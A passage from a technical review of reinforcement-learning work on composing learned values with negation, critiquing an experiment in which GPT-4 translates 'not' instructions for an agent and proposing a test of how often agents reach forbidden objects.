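Cohen and colleagues tested 162 instructions. With GPT-4 as the language model, the agent reached a 92% success rate after 19 million steps of pretraining and 600,000 further steps. An agent given the correct expressions also reached 92%, so a better language model could hardly have raised the rate. The baseline, a single network trained on images and instructions together, reached about 80% after 21 million steps. With GPT-3.5, the agent did no better than the baselines, and many of the saved expressions were inconsistent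 or needlessly complicated.

In another experiment, the agents were trained on a random half of the instructions and tested on the rest. The GPT-4 agent performed about equally well on both halves, while the baseline did worse on the new instructions.

### How much the instructions test "not"

Cohen and colleagues do not report a separate success rate for instructions with "not", but their list of sentence patterns shows how many there are. Each of the 18 pairs of a colour and a shape has eight patterns, six of which contain "not". Each colour and each shape, nine in all, also appears alone, once with "not" and once without. In total, 117 of the 162 instructions (18 × 6 + 9) contain "not".

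If every instruction counts equally, an overall success rate of 92% requires a rate of at least about 89% on the negated instructions. That minimum assumes the other 45 never fail.

Many negated instructions are easy, however. For example, any object except a yellow box satisfies "pick up an object that is not yellow or not a box". If the environment draws the four extra objects evenly from all 18 kinds, an agent that picked up an object at random would succeed on about 68% of the negated instructions, about 40% of the others, and about 60% overall, which makes the baseline's 80% less impressive.

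The test for saving an expression has the same weakness. Under the same assumption, picking up any object satisfies the yellow-box instruction about 96% of the time, so an expression that left out the prohibition could pass the 92% threshold.

The experiment does not test reflection of separately learned values either, because the base functions are copies of universal and empty slices, and the copied value cancels as it does in the original skill machines. The results concern translation and slice selection more than reflection. They show that a language model can learn where to put "not" in an expression and that an agent can act on slices copied from neural networks.

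Cohen and colleagues give "Don't start the oven" as an example of an instruction that negation makes possible, but in all 117 tested instructions, "not" helps describe an object that the agent should pick up. None requires the agent to refrain from something while it does another task.

### The missing test

Most of the evidence for negating separately trained networks comes from "exclusive or", and the experiments with more prohibitions leave its effect unclear:

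| Experiment | Tasks with "not" | Does it isolate reflection of separately trained networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Object game, 2020 | 1 of 3 compositions in each version | No comparison with slice selection |
| Object game, 2026 | 1 of 5 | Yes, but only for one forbidden object |
| Safety Gym, 2026 | 3 of 6 | Only the base-task method uses it, and results are combined |
| Language instructions | 117 of 162 | No, the base functions are copied slices |

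Work on stricter prohibitions does not test a "not" that the agent derives from values it has already learned. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2024), in *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*, describe a waste truck that must avoid residential areas only when it carries hazardous waste. They train strict prohibitions of this kind directly, as they did in their 2023 paper.

None of these experiments measures how often an agent trained on images accidentally ends at a forbidden goal. Such accidents matter because they can make the recovery step choose a dangerous action even when every slice is exact. In the versions with a "pick up" action, a slip can move the agent onto a forbidden object, but the agent still has to choose to collect it.

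The object game would need only small changes to test this. "Purple", "blue" and "square" distinguish all six objects, so an agent with these base tasks and the two bounding tasks can express all 64 possible tasks. In every task, touching any object should end the run, and moves should sometimes slip. The low reward must also be low enough to make a detour around forbidden objects worthwhile.

Researchers could compare reflection, slice selection and networks trained directly on a sample of the negated tasks, including tasks such as "neither blue nor square", over many training runs. The results should separate episodes that end at a forbidden object from episodes that time out. A gap between reflection and slice selection would measure the harm from combining inaccurate values. If slice selection also ended at forbidden objects more often than the directly trained networks did, the recovery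 step would be a likely cause.
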